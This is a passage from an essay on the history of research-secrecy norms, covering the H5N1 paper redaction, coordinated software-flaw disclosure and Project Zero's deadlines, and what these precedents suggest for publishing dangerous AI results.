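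In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full. The advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his final manuscript abroad. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

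The authors and editors in this case were willing to withhold the details, but the plan collapsed because it had no practical way to share them with the right people. Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computers for virus data, which would fill that gap. The dispute also moved control to an earlier stage. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the authors have done the work, colleagues have heard about it at conferences, and an editor can remove only the written details. In March 2012 the US government began to require its agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and related threats worse, and in 2017 it resumed the funding under a new review system.

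### Software flaws and the disclosure deadline

People who find security flaws in software have usually wanted the maker to fix them, but in the 1980s and 1990s many companies ignored their reports or threatened to sue. Some researchers responded by immediately posting every detail on public mailing lists. This embarrassed companies into acting, but it also revealed the flaws to attackers before any fix existed. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later.

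A deadline is the usual way to keep delayed disclosure from being put off indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. The 90 days start when the team reports a flaw to the company responsible. If the company releases a fix in that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. A company that needs slightly longer can ask for up to two more weeks. If the company does nothing, Project Zero publishes anyway. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

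The finder enforces this system by threatening to publish, which she can do alone and without any authority over the company. The company can avoid embarrassment by fixing its product, and the finder gets public credit either way, so both gain from cooperating.

In a 2016 survey organised by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 92% of security researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. People who sell flaws to criminals or spies probably didn't answer, so the true share is probably lower. Of those who responded, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company. Companies have mostly cooperated with Google's Project Zero. Of the 376 flaws it reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, the makers had fixed 351 (93%) by early 2022, though some fixes came after the deadline. The average fix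 took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most other finders lack Google's lawyers and publicity, so they may get slower answers.

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for the same practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, used this comparison to criticize OpenAI in an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, pointing out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. But security researchers can keep the delay short because a company is repairing a particular fault in the meantime, and there is no comparable repair for fake articles.

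By 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to strain the 90-day disclosure deadline in computer security. If a program's maintainer can fix ten flaws a month and receives 100 reports on the same day, for example, 70 will still be open when the 90 days run out. Publishing them on schedule would penalize a maintainer who had worked as fast as possible. A longer deadline would help the maintainer but leave users exposed for longer to anyone else who finds the same flaws.

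The risk that someone else will independently find the same flaw also grows as the tools improve. Suppose that other people have a 5% chance of finding it each month, which gives them a 14% chance over three months. If capable models raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance becomes 66%, and keeping the flaw secret for 90 days will usually protect very little. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on recently disclosed Chrome flaws suggest that the 30 days Project Zero allows for installing updates are also becoming more dangerous for anyone who is slow to install them. Finders could use models to help write a proposed repair to send with each report, but somebody would still have to check that the repair works and does not break anything.

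### What made people comply

| Norm | Who proposed it | Who refused or broke it | Main reason to comply | How long work was held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Szilard and other refugees | Joliot's group | Persuasion | A few weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Breit, with journal editors | Nobody openly, once it was in place | War | Up to about five years |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Berg and other leading biologists | Cline deliberately, UCSF at first by mistake | Research funding and fear of legislation | Seven months for the moratorium |
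| H5N1 redaction | A government advisory board | Nobody, but the board reversed its advice | Requests to authors and journals | About six months |
| Disclosure deadlines for software | Security researchers | Slow companies, and finders who publish at once or sell | Threat of publication | Usually about three months |

Persuasion alone worked in two of these episodes, when Berg abandoned Mertz's experiment and when biologists observed the 1974 moratorium. In both, scientists gave up particular experiments for a limited time and risked little by waiting. Joliot would have had to indefinitely give up a lead in one of the most important races in physics, on the word of people he hardly knew.

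Journal editors mattered a great deal in 1940 because nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. But Tate had also been part of the 1939 plan, which failed. A gatekeeper can make an existing agreement much easier to run, but cannot create one when people are free to publish elsewhere.

Formal law played little role in the first three decades. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. In 1946 a senior official told Tate that he had no legal obligation to consult anyone before publishing the withheld physics papers, but advised him to be careful about the Espionage Act. The possibility of a law was more useful, because it gave scientists a reason to police one another.

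Public criticism often helped to define these norms. The 1940 protest made physicists more aware of which results were dangerous, and the Cline affair led to detailed rules for gene therapy. But the people criticised were always under other pressure too, from the war in the first case and from a funding agency in the second. Criticism also cannot explain the 1974 moratorium, which scientists observed before anyone had broken it.

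These examples probably make norms look more successful than they usually are. Historians write about Asilomar because it produced rules that lasted, while few people keep the letters from an appeal that every recipient ignored. Szilard's failure in 1939 is well documented largely because the bomb made it important. Cook-Deegan can count only the breaches that became public, and the one at UCSF might have stayed private without a reporter at *Science*. The examples may also leave out some successes, since a group that kept a dangerous discovery secret would leave no record, but nobody can say how common that is.

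AI research has some of the conditions that helped the older norms take hold. Its leading companies, like the biologists of 1977, know that an accident at one laboratory could lead to regulation of them all. Governments have begun to treat the most capable models as a security matter, which could create some of the pressure that war created in 1940. However, that kind of pressure works best within one country. Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published but had no influence over anyone in Germany.

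AI research also lacks other conditions that supported the older norms. Researchers can publish without a journal, and the richest laboratories don't depend on public grants. The closest equivalent to Tate's office may be the few companies that host models or supply computing, such as Google, which supplied computing for both copies of GPT-2.

AI conferences could most easily copy the method that Szilard's group and Breit both used to protect authors' credit. A conference could accept a paper, record the date, and keep the dangerous part private until the reason for secrecy had passed. A doctoral student would then lose much less by withholding dangerous results. This method would do little to restrain a company that makes its money from the model itself, and someone whom rival researchers trusted would still have to decide when to publish.
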